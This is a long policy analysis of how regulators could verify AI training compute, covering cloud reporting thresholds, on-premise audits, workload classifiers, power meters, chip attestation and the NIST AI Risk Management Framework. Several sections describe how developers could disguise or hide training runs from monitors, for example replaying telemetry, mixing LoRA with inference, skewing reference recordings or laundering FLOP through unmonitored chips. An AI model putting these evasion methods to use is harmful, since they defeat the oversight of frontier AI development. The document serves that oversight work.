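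The trigger has to be well below the 10²⁶ threshold to catch training runs split among providers. If it were a third of the threshold, at least one provider would report whenever a developer split a run above the threshold among three companies, and the regulator could then ask the other two about the same customer. Catching a split among ten providers would require a trigger of 10²⁵. A customer would reach that by renting about 3,200 H100s for three months, so the system would probably cover many companies that are far from training a frontier model.

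A high total could include inference and experiments, so it would not prove that a developer had trained a large model. It would add little to what officials already suspected about the best-known developers. The system would be more useful for finding a developer that nobody was watching, though the regulator would learn only whom to question.

Privacy is probably the easiest objection to answer. Customers of this size are almost always companies, and the records don't include their data, code or users' conversations. The records do name owners and directors, so the system would need limits on who could see those names and how long the regulator could keep them.

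Trade secrets are a harder problem. A sudden rise in chip-hours can show that a developer is training a new model and roughly how much it is spending. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out chips, so they would very much like to know what a rival orders from another provider. Sending records only to the regulator would keep providers from seeing one another's customer data, but a leak could still be very damaging. Rounding the figures or delaying the reports would reduce the harm, but with delays the regulator would be more likely to learn of a training run only after it had finished.

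Competition law is another reason for providers to report to a regulator rather than to each other. Rivals that exchange lists of customers and volumes can use them to divide up a market or keep prices high, and both US and EU law restrict such exchanges. One-way reports to a regulator, without prices, carry much less risk. If providers needed to share information directly, Congress could write an exemption, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for companies sharing information about cyber threats.

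Foreign jurisdiction is the most serious objection. A US law can't easily force a provider in another country to hand over customer records, and local privacy or secrecy laws may forbid it. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could place a third of its training with a provider outside the system. BIS has some leverage because most large data centre operators want US chips, and it could make record sharing a condition of the export licence. The January 2026 rule already uses such a condition to obtain lists of cloud users. Licence conditions wouldn't work for providers that use Huawei or smuggled chips, and some governments would resent having their companies report to Washington. A shared scheme among allied countries would be more acceptable but take longer to negotiate.

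A developer can also do some of the training on its own chips. If the developer in the example had bought hardware and run the reinforcement learning stage on it, the two remaining providers would have reported a combined 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the regulator would have had to get the figure for the rest from the developer.

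## Auditing a declared compute figure

When a developer trains a model in its own data centre, it owns the chips, runs the cluster and declares the compute total, so no cloud provider has logs or invoices that an auditor could compare with the declaration. The chip seller has a record of what it delivered, and the electricity supplier knows how much power the site drew, but neither knows what the chips calculated.

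An on-premise developer can also tamper with more of the evidence than a cloud tenant can. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes a cloud tenant, which controls only the software it installs on rented machines, from a hardware operator, which controls everything on them. Either could disguise a training run as another kind of job, but the operator could also alter the logs and sensor readings before an auditor saw them.

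### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work a developer declares with the work its hardware could have done. If the declared work uses nearly all of that capacity, too little remains for a large undeclared training run.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. At peak 16-bit speed they could perform:

20,000 × (7.776 × 10⁶ seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

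The developer declares one training run of 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no others. The auditor wants to know whether the cluster could have trained a second model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for its most advanced class of models.

| Assumed utilisation | What the cluster could have done (FLOP) | Left after the declared run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | Nothing; the declared run wouldn't fit |
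| 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 60% | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

At 40% utilisation, the remainder is too small for a second run of that size, but at 60% there is room for three. A second run becomes possible at about 42%, so an error of a few percentage points in utilisation can change the audit's result, even if the auditor has counted the chips and days correctly.

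The auditor can't simply accept the developer's own utilisation figure, because a developer hiding computation would report a low one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) put the possible range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They want the auditor to assume a high value, so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than the auditor expected.

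However, a high assumption also produces false alarms. If the chips really averaged 36%, the declared run filled all 90 days and the developer hid nothing. An auditor who assumed 60% would still find 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained.

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation a developer could achieve in practice on that kind of job and cluster. The auditor could help an inefficient developer reach it. They note that training runs already commonly achieve around 50%. Using such an estimate would reduce the false alarms, but in the example, assuming 50% utilisation still leaves room for two hidden runs.

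Electricity meters on each server would show when the chips were active. If the meters showed that the whole cluster was down for ten of the 90 days, the most it could have done at 60% would fall from 9.2 to 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the remaining hours, the auditor needs evidence of what the chips were doing.

### Repeated operations

An auditor could try to read utilisation from the chips themselves. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates it for H100 and newer GB200 chips by multiplying a counter of activity in the chip's matrix-multiplication units by the chip's clock speed as a share of its maximum.

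The compute figure that developers usually report covers only the forward and backward passes. The matrix-unit counter includes everything those units do, even multiplying the zeros that software adds to fit data into fixed-size blocks, but it misses arithmetic elsewhere on the chip. It also works the same way for every number format, so the auditor needs to know the format to convert the reading into a number of operations.

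Recomputation, or repeating operations to save memory, complicates the comparison further. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a developer that declares 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The lower figure could be correct under the European Commission's rules, which exclude repeated operations, but an auditor who counted operations on the chips would get the higher one.

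If the auditor allows for recomputation, a dishonest developer can claim the allowance without recomputing anything. In the example cluster, repeating every forward pass would add a third to the declared run's compute, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that falsely claimed to do this could hide the training of a second model above the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues consider capping the number of hardware operations per declared operation. The strictest cap would ban recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient. It seems better to inspect the declared job and check how much computation it repeats.

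### Other checks and how ready they are

Five kinds of evidence could support the accounting. In the table's last column, the feasibility levels and years are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024. The other ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026).

| Check | What it can prove | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | Who wrote a record, and that nobody has changed it since | Job records and saved weights | High feasibility, under 1 year |
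| Re-running a sample | That a declared job happened as described | Code, data, weights and a trusted cluster | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years; requires R&D |
| Workload classification | That chips were probably training, or probably weren't | Chip readings or external sensors | High feasibility, under 2 years, if the auditor first records permitted work; deployable now where users cooperate |
| Power readings | When chips were active, and roughly how hard they worked | Meters on servers or on the site's supply | Deployable now for coarse detection |
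| Attestation of use | That a particular chip produced a measurement | Chips or add-on processors with secure meters and keys | Medium feasibility, 2–5 years; requires R&D |

Scher and Thiergart were considering a government trying to cheat on a treaty. A regulator checking a company in its own country has an easier task, because it can question staff, demand documents and punish false statements.

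### Logs and re-running

A digital signature ties a log to whoever signed it and reveals later changes, but it doesn't prove that the log is true. To make a log testable, the developer has to record enough for someone else to repeat the work: the data, the settings, the random seed and regular saved copies of the model's weights.

The auditor can then pick a saved copy at random, re-run the training that followed it and compare the result with the next saved copy. Suppose the developer divides its 90-day run into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes, and 5% of them are false. Re-running 60 random segments would give the auditor a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. Those 60 segments account for 0.6% of the declared compute, or 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about ten days at 40% utilisation.

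Storage is a bigger burden for the developer. Ten thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model take up at least 20 petabytes. Keeping fewer copies reduces storage, but the auditor then has to re-run longer segments.

Re-running declared work is the best evidence that it took place. Without a re-run, auditors have to assume that it did, and a developer could invent a large, harmless job to explain hours spent on something else. But a successful re-run does not show whether jobs are missing from the log. A developer might also design code or data specifically to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open research problem. They suggest that a developer could submit two versions of its code, one easy to inspect and one that runs at the original speed, and the auditor could check that their outputs match.

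The auditor also needs the code, data and weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would therefore do the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust, and the only output would be whether the declaration was correct. They rate the method as medium in large part because this data centre would have to be built so that neither side could use it to steal or leak the material.

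### Tests of workload classification

A classifier could help with the unexplained hours by showing whether the chips were training a model. The 95% accuracy cited earlier for cloud monitoring came from recordings of a real cluster, the MIT Supercloud, but its users had no reason to disguise their work. More recent experiments have tested disguised workloads on much smaller systems.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs of training, inference and other jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, using machines with up to eight chips. Once a second, they recorded nine built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software classified 98.2% of cases correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs as training. At that rate, one check of the example cluster's 2,500 eight-chip servers would wrongly flag about 77 of them if all were running inference.

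They also designed 20 families of disguise and tested each one against detection software that had been given no examples of it. The detection rate fell below 90% for five of the 20, and accuracy on the hardest cases ranged from 43% to 87%. One of the hardest cases mixed inference with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that updates only a small number of parameters.

These results depend on genuine readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, where the operator's software can't alter the measurement. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy across 17 language models and 25 other workloads.

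When tested on each disguise after training on the others, a classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It was much less reliable on the fourth, LoRA mixed with inference, where the 95% interval for its detection rate was 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when training updates the weights raised that rate to at least 98%.

In these tests, disguising training also cut its speed by 28% to 69%, so a hidden run would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. If the same held on the example cluster, the 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP left over at 60% utilisation would allow between 1.1 and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of useful hidden training. Combining accounting and classification therefore works better than using either alone.

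An auditor may be able to detect hidden training without knowing in advance what it looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 while it was idle or running inference, then used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

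That is a good result for one chip, but 20,000 such monitors would together raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour. This estimate is based on a single false alarm, so the real number could be much lower or higher. The auditor would have to combine readings across servers before investigating anything.

The reference recordings are another weakness. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm level stopped the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training. The monitor raised no extra alarms, so the auditor would not have noticed the problem. When Kimpson instead left a type of permitted work out of the recordings, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which would at least have alerted the auditor.

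### What power readings can settle

Individual probes on 20,000 chips would be expensive to install and protect. A meter on the whole site's power supply is much simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to use such a meter to detect the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

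An operator could avoid detection in up to 73% of those recordings by making the amount of work vary widely from step to step. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to train a model equally well.

But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm could trigger the detector. The method suits a site that claims to run only inference. The developer in the worked example has declared a training run, so the auditor would already expect a training signal.

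In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) also asked how much work of any type a power meter could reveal. They measured the energy per operation on an A100 and found that it varied 25-fold with the number format and the data, and twofold even with the format fixed at 16 bits. A developer can therefore declare work that could plausibly have used a lot of energy, do it with less, and put the remainder towards undeclared work.

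In a test on one A100 chip, the hidden work reached 41% of the operations the chip could perform at full speed. The theoretical upper limit was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. If these results applied to the example cluster, 41% would be about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the entire declared run.

Other information narrows the gap. If the auditor re-runs the declared work and knows the chips' clock speed, the limit falls to an estimated 34%. It falls to 5.9% if the auditor can also assume that the hidden work resembles ordinary language-model calculations and that the chips were already warmed up. On the example cluster, a 5.9% limit would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just too little for a hidden run at the EU threshold. However, no method of independently checking the clock speed is ready to use, and without one Kimpson and colleagues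 put the limit at about 100% even after re-running. A power meter is useful for catching chips that are idle or busy when they should not be, but it is a poor way to count operations.

### Attestation by the chip

A chip that counted its own operations and signed the result would remove much of this guesswork. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three levels of detail a chip could report: the amount of computation, the type of workload, or specific facts about the workload without revealing the code or data.

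H100s already count floating-point operations and record their power use and network traffic, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them suitable for domestic rules where companies mostly cooperate, but weak against anyone determined to cheat. The H100 can also prove what software it is running. However, a frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and the taxonomy reported in April 2026 that this proof did not yet work for jobs spanning several.

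*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which places a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. These processors issue "receipts" for the data they handled and what the chips did with it. Other processors combine the receipts until a single record describes how the whole model was produced.

The total could still be wrong if a developer trained a model partway on unmonitored chips and then loaded it into the monitored cluster as ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this FLOP "laundering". It proposes that the log record the size and digital fingerprint of everything that enters from outside. The log would be small, about 30 megabytes for a million sources.

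*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, if a chip company started now, metering would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and late 2034. Scher and Thiergart think one version of a secure processor that sits beside existing chips could be ready for retrofitting within two years of starting work.

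### Missing hardware

All of these checks depend on a complete list of the developer's hardware. If the developer in the example also rented 5,000 H100s for the same 90 days, those chips could perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, enough for the second model that the audit had apparently ruled out. The auditor would need the cloud provider's records for those chips over the same dates, and would have to check that the provider and the developer hadn't both counted them as their own capacity, or both left them out.

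Older chips are easy to overlook, but ten thousand A100s, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second, could perform 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, nearly enough for a hidden run alone. They need their own utilisation estimate, and a classifier trained on other chips may work less well on them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier stayed above 90% accuracy when trained on one model of data-centre chip and tested on another, but often scored below 50% when trained on consumer chips and tested on data-centre ones.

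Work spread over many sites causes a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an analysis showing that a developer could have divided the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, into 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP each. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training runs, but an auditor should add up a developer's compute across all its sites before applying any threshold.

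An auditor can reduce the work by ruling out hardware that couldn't have taken part in a large run. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of about 128 closely linked chips with very slow connections to everything else. Such a group can still be used to answer users' questions in text, but it can't exchange training updates quickly enough with other groups. An inspector could check the cabling without seeing any code and wouldn't need to measure utilisation. Better methods for training over slow connections would make the limit less effective.

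An audit of declared sites misses any site the developer leaves out. Baker and colleagues would look for such sites partly through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might know about an undeclared data centre.

### Who could carry out the audit

An auditor employed by the developer would be the cheapest choice and could see everything without secrets leaving the company. They could find forgotten jobs, double counting and arithmetic mistakes, which may well be more common than fraud. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that ordinary accounting might miss deliberate misstatement, and an employee has an incentive not to look hard for it.

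An outside firm would be more independent, though less so if the developer chose and paid it. For chip exports, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, which would let checks expand without many more government staff. No such accreditation system exists yet. The FRONTIER Act would give annual auditors wide access to a developer's records, so Congress could require them to check the compute figure too, without creating a new profession. Re-running training would still require specialist skills and a secure cluster.

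A government body has the strongest powers to demand evidence and punish lies, and it can compare a declaration with chip sales and intelligence reports. BIS is poorly suited to the job because it is already short of resources and its export powers don't cover an American developer using chips at home. The 1,000 H100s in the re-running example would cost $25 million at $25,000 each, or more than 5% of the $450 million the administration has requested for the whole agency. The European Commission has a clearer legal basis for an audit because it can already demand records and fine companies for false figures.

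The right auditor also depends on who might be cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that companies would mainly exploit weak software or disguise their workloads, while governments could tamper with chip designs before manufacture. A company's own staff could reasonably prepare the accounts, with an accredited firm choosing and re-running the samples and the regulator handling penalties. A treaty between rival governments would need short-notice inspections, hardware attestation and destructive testing of sample chips. The taxonomy cites an assessment that auditing at that level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

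## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework says about compute

An audit of training compute starts with the developer's records. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the US government's main general guidance on managing AI risk. Much of it concerns documentation, but it gives no instructions for recording compute. An organisation could file a compute record under several of the framework's headings, but it could also satisfy every heading without calculating a FLOP total.

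### Purpose, legal basis and functions

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is intended to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI to manage its risks. NIST wrote it for organisations of every size in every sector.

NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which covers both a bank's fraud filter and a frontier language model. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so each organisation decides within legal and industry limits.

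The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital is considering software that ranks patients by urgency. Under govern, the hospital would decide who is responsible for the software and which policies apply. Under map, it would work out whom the software could harm and how, then decide whether to go ahead. Under measure, it would test the software for accuracy, bias and security before and after launch. Under manage, it would deal with the most serious risks first and prepare to switch the software off if it failed.

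NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a single sentence describing an outcome. MEASURE 2.12, for example, is the twelfth subcategory in the second category of the MEASURE function. None of the 72 mentions compute, chips or FLOP. An appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software lists the computational cost of developing AI, but as an environmental concern, not as a quantity to record.

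Two companion documents suggest actions for the subcategories. Organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions in NIST's online Playbook as they like. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content.

### Where a compute record could go

Three parts of the Core come closest to compute:

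| Part of the Core | Compute record an organisation might keep | Unit and threshold | Recipient, deadline and outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6: inventory of AI systems | Training FLOP for each system | No unit. NIST prefers a list of all systems, or at least the high-risk ones | The organisation's own staff; it sets the dates; no outside check |
| GOVERN 6 and MAP 4: third parties | Provider, chip type and chip-hours for rented compute; training compute of any model from another company | No unit. GOVERN 6.2 covers "high-risk" systems but has no definition of them | Staff, and suppliers where a contract says so; no deadline; the organisation may check its suppliers |
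| MEASURE 2.12: environmental impact | Chip-hours and energy for training and use | The Profile suggests energy and water consumption, with no unit or level | Staff; no deadline; outside assessors optional |

Under MEASURE 1.3, people who didn't build a system should take part in regular assessments of it. They can be the organisation's own experts, so a company can meet this outcome without showing its records to anyone outside.

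The *Govern* chapter of NIST's Playbook describes an AI inventory as an organised database that could hold system documentation, links to source code, incident response plans and contact details. Staff should be able to use it to find out when a model was last refreshed or how many models the organisation has in use. The Generative AI Profile suggests also recording where the data came from, known faults and which foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on) a system uses. Neither document lists training compute among the items to record.

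A developer could easily add it. To be useful to an auditor, the entry would need more than a total:

- the counting rule, including how it treats synthetic data and reinforcement learning;
- the method of calculation and the utilisation it assumes;
- the type and number of chips, with dates, for each site or cloud provider;
- the training compute of any base model;
- the location of the training logs and the name of someone who can explain them.

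Even a complete entry would describe only one system. To account for compute, an auditor needs a list of the developer's chips and of every large job run on them, including failed training runs, which may never become systems with their own entries. The Profile's suggestion on document retention covers the history of tests and of methods for tracing digital content, so a developer could follow it and still delete its training logs.

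GOVERN 6 and MAP 4 cover what an organisation gets from third parties, which for many developers includes their computing power. NIST's introduction to the govern function refers to "third-party software or hardware systems and data", but the subcategories name only software, data and AI systems or technologies, though GOVERN 6 also mentions "other supply chain issues". The Profile's examples of third-party components are datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries. A developer can reasonably file its cloud records under these categories, but NIST does not list them.

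The Profile suggests contracts that specify content ownership, usage rights, quality standards and security requirements, along with a list of approved service providers. Adding chip-hours would take little work because cloud invoices already include them. A record of chip-hours would be most useful for a developer that splits training among several providers.

To apply the European Commission's one-third test, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model needs to know how much compute the original developer used. NIST suggests that organisations re-evaluate models they have built on third-party models, but it doesn't suggest asking the original developer for this figure.

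MEASURE 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, is the closest the framework comes to measuring compute. The Profile lists "high compute resource utilization" as a source of environmental harm and suggests measuring or estimating energy and water use for training, fine-tuning and deployment. NIST acknowledges that there was no agreed method for estimating these impacts.

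A developer could calculate the energy from its chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts if the whole site needs twice as much power as its chips:

70 million hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 98 million kilowatt-hours

Estimating compute from energy use is much less reliable than estimating energy use from compute, because chips differ in efficiency and the same amount of electricity could power very different amounts of training. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document both, so neither has to be estimated from the other.

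The Profile also suggests comparing the resources a model uses at inference time with any additional resources needed for training. Extra training can reduce the compute needed at inference. Suppose a developer uses an extra 10²⁴ FLOP in training so that a model with 50 billion parameters performs as well as one with 100 billion. At two operations per parameter per token, the smaller model saves 10¹¹ FLOP on every token it processes, so the developer recovers the extra training compute after ten trillion tokens. Making this comparison requires a compute or energy figure for both stages, so a developer that follows the suggestion carefully will probably end up with much of the record a regulator would want.

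**Model documentation.** Under MEASURE 2.9 of the Profile, NIST suggests documenting a model's architecture, training algorithms, fine-tuning methods, data sources and evaluation data, among other details. This list resembles the technical documentation that the EU requires. It doesn't include the figures needed to calculate training compute, which are the numbers of parameters and tokens for the design formula, or the numbers of chips and hours for the hardware formula.

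### Two firms that follow the framework

Two companies could both say they follow the AI RMF in full while using very different amounts of compute. The first might fine-tune an existing model with 10²² FLOP, which takes about 7,000 H100-hours, or less than five days on 64 chips. This would cost about $7,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024. The second might train a new model with just over 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten thousand times as much, for about $70 million.

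Both claims can be true. NIST lets users choose among the categories and subcategories, and says the actions are not a checklist. Even if "in full" means all 72 outcomes, each company can list its model in an inventory, assess its suppliers, estimate its environmental impact and review the results on its own schedule. The framework has no examiner to reject either claim.

Treating the two companies alike is defensible for an organisation's own purposes. If the first company's model ranks hospital patients and the second's has no users yet, the first has more urgent work to do on accuracy and bias, and a compute figure wouldn't help much with that work. The figure would help a government official who wants to know which company might have built a model with dangerous new abilities, but a statement that both follow the AI RMF doesn't include it.

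The Profile does suggest that before developing "highly capable models", developers plan regular tests of whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST doesn't define "highly capable", so the second company could decide that its model doesn't qualify, which would be harder to argue if NIST had set a compute threshold.

The second company's strongest reason to calculate its total is GOVERN 1.1, under which an organisation should understand and document its legal obligations. If the company operates in the EU and California, it can't do that properly without knowing whether it has passed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI RMF leads to a compute record indirectly, since the unit and the threshold come from laws outside the framework. Where no such law applies, GOVERN 1.1 gives the company no reason to calculate the total.

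### Andre Barbe's request

NIST received a proposal to include compute before it finished the framework. On 28 September 2022, Andre Barbe, an independent researcher, commented that the second draft referred to AI applications "deemed to be high-risk" without defining the term. He argued that risk is subjective, but that a model's capabilities are easier to quantify and tend to increase with compute. He quoted OpenAI's remark that algorithms and data are hard to track while compute is "unusually quantifiable".

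Barbe was mainly worried about misuse. He thought larger models would write more believable text, which could help people spread disinformation or harass others. He asked NIST to recommend training compute as one measure of a model's risk of misuse.

NIST didn't adopt the idea. The final Core, published four months later, still has the phrase "deemed to be high-risk" in GOVERN 6.2, with no definition and no measure of compute. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST warns that measurements of risk can be oversimplified, gamed, or relied on in unexpected ways. These objections all apply to compute thresholds, which may explain NIST's decision.

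A compute measure would also have been irrelevant to most of the framework's users, since even a hiring tool trained on one chip can discriminate against thousands of applicants. But this is a weak objection to Barbe's suggestion, because he had asked for compute to be only one measure, and only of misuse. NIST could have put it in a paragraph just for developers of large models. Thirteen months after his letter, President Biden's executive order used compute thresholds to decide which developers had to report to the government.

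NIST came a little closer to meeting Barbe's other request, which was to recommend data cards (standard summaries of the essential facts about a dataset). The final Core doesn't mention them, but the Playbook's references include papers on similar documents, and the Profile suggests recording how an organisation collected its data and where the data came from.

### The drafts on misuse of foundation models

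NIST returned to the subject in AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that later became CAISI, wrote two drafts of it. They offer developers voluntary guidelines on preventing people from deliberately using powerful models to cause harm, for example by making weapons or attacking computer systems.

The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), discusses compute in a section on why dangerous capabilities are hard to predict. Developers can often improve a model with more data, parameters or compute. The institute calls these factors "useful heuristics in some instances" but says their precision is limited and their relationship to capabilities and misuse is uncertain. Unlike Heim and Koessler, the institute doesn't propose using compute even as a first filter.

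The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), mentioned only the compute used to build a model. The second draft refers to compute used "to build or run" one. OpenAI released its first reasoning model between the two drafts.

Both drafts take their definition of a dual-use foundation model from the 2023 executive order. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many kinds of task, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The definition has no FLOP figure, and the parameter count can't replace one because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A model with 20 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train on one trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10²⁴ on 30 trillion.

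A developer could still use compute when following the guidelines. They recommend forecasting a model's capabilities before training it, based on similar models already in use and other factors such as the resources available for development. If the new model will use ten times the compute of the closest existing one, the developer has good reason to treat the forecast as uncertain. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing a model more often during development when a forecast is uncertain. The institute's lists of what to document include the existing models used for comparison and the expected differences in capability, but not the compute used for the new model or the existing ones.

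The second draft gives cloud providers a small role. It recommends that they protect model weights with physical security and cybersecurity, and that developers work with them and others to track incidents of misuse. The institute didn't adopt the proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers also report on their large customers' compute use.

The public could comment on the second draft until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

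### Why BIS was to collect the reports

The 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department two jobs. NIST was assigned to write guidance for AI developers, and it produced the Generative AI Profile and AI 800-1. BIS was responsible for collecting mandatory reports from developers and owners of computing clusters.

| Part of the Commerce Department | Main work on AI | Can it make a company report compute? |
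|---|---|---|
| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Leads the AI RMF | No |
| CAISI, also within NIST | Works with developers to test models | No |
| BIS | Runs export controls; surveyed large AI developers in 2024 | Yes, where a law such as the Defense Production Act allows it |

BIS already ran compulsory surveys of defence industries under the Defense Production Act, so it could demand answers. NIST wrote the AI RMF under a law that provides for voluntary guidance, so developers could have ignored a compute questionnaire sent on that basis.

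Confidentiality was probably another consideration. NIST develops guidance in public, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned people commenting on AI 800-1 that their comments could be released under the Freedom of Information Act. A public comment process would be a poor way to collect details of a company's next training run. The Defense Production Act's own confidentiality rules gave companies more protection.

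NIST also depends on developers' cooperation. Companies volunteer comments on its drafts and give CAISI access to models for testing. Some would probably share less if the same agency could fine them for a late report.

As the government's measurement agency, NIST could still have published a standard method for counting training compute, which BIS could then have required companies to use. The European Commission's guidelines set out such a method for the AI Act. NIST does not appear to have produced an equivalent, so a US developer that wants to record its compute has to decide for itself how to treat synthetic data, failed runs and repeated operations.

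When President Trump revoked the 2023 order, he removed the instruction for the BIS survey. The revocation did not affect the AI RMF because NIST developed it under the 2020 Act. NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile under the revoked order but still offers it on its website.

### The revision

NIST is now rewriting the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told it in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes concerns compute directly, but the instruction on climate change could affect it. The words "climate change" don't appear in the Core, but MEASURE 2.12 refers to environmental impact and sustainability. If NIST interprets its instructions broadly and removes that subcategory, the framework will lose the part most likely to lead a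 company to measure its computing.

More than 16 months after the Action Plan, NIST's website still describes the revision as in progress. The revision is one of more than 25 actions in the plan that name NIST, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found the plan's 103 recommendations in varying states of progress in late August. NIST intends to update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework.

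On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile that will guide critical infrastructure operators on managing risk when they use AI. Most operators buy AI systems and don't train large models, so the profile seems unlikely to include rules on training compute. It could more usefully cover dependence on rented compute. For example, a power company whose control software runs in one cloud region should know what would happen if that region failed.

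If NIST renames the framework to match the September 2026 order on "superintelligence", the new title will describe the contents poorly. The current definition of an AI system includes simple fraud filters, which few people would call superintelligent. Some companies might also conclude from the title that the guidance is only for developers of the most advanced models, even though NIST wrote it for everyone.

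The version number will give some idea of how much has changed, because NIST planned to change the first number only for a major revision and to call a minor one 1.1. It also expected to hold a formal review by 2028, with input from people who work on AI.

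## How other rules give a voluntary framework force

NIST can't make anyone follow the AI RMF, but legislators, customers and the companies themselves can attach consequences to voluntary guidance. There are four main routes:

| Route | How it works | Example | Does it produce a compute record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | A law protects organisations that follow the guidance | Texas's AI law | No |
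| Required reference | A law makes organisations consider the guidance when they write their own policies | Montana's Right to Compute Act; California's SB 53 | Montana: no. California: only if the developer promises one |
| Contract or procurement | A buyer makes the guidance a condition of the sale | US defence contracts, for NIST's cybersecurity guidance | Only if the contract requires one |
| Public pledge | Companies publicly promise to take certain steps | The White House's Joint Commitment | No |

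A law that refers to the AI RMF gives force only to what the framework contains. None of the framework's 72 outcomes mentions compute, so a company can satisfy most such laws without calculating a FLOP total.

### Texas's defence

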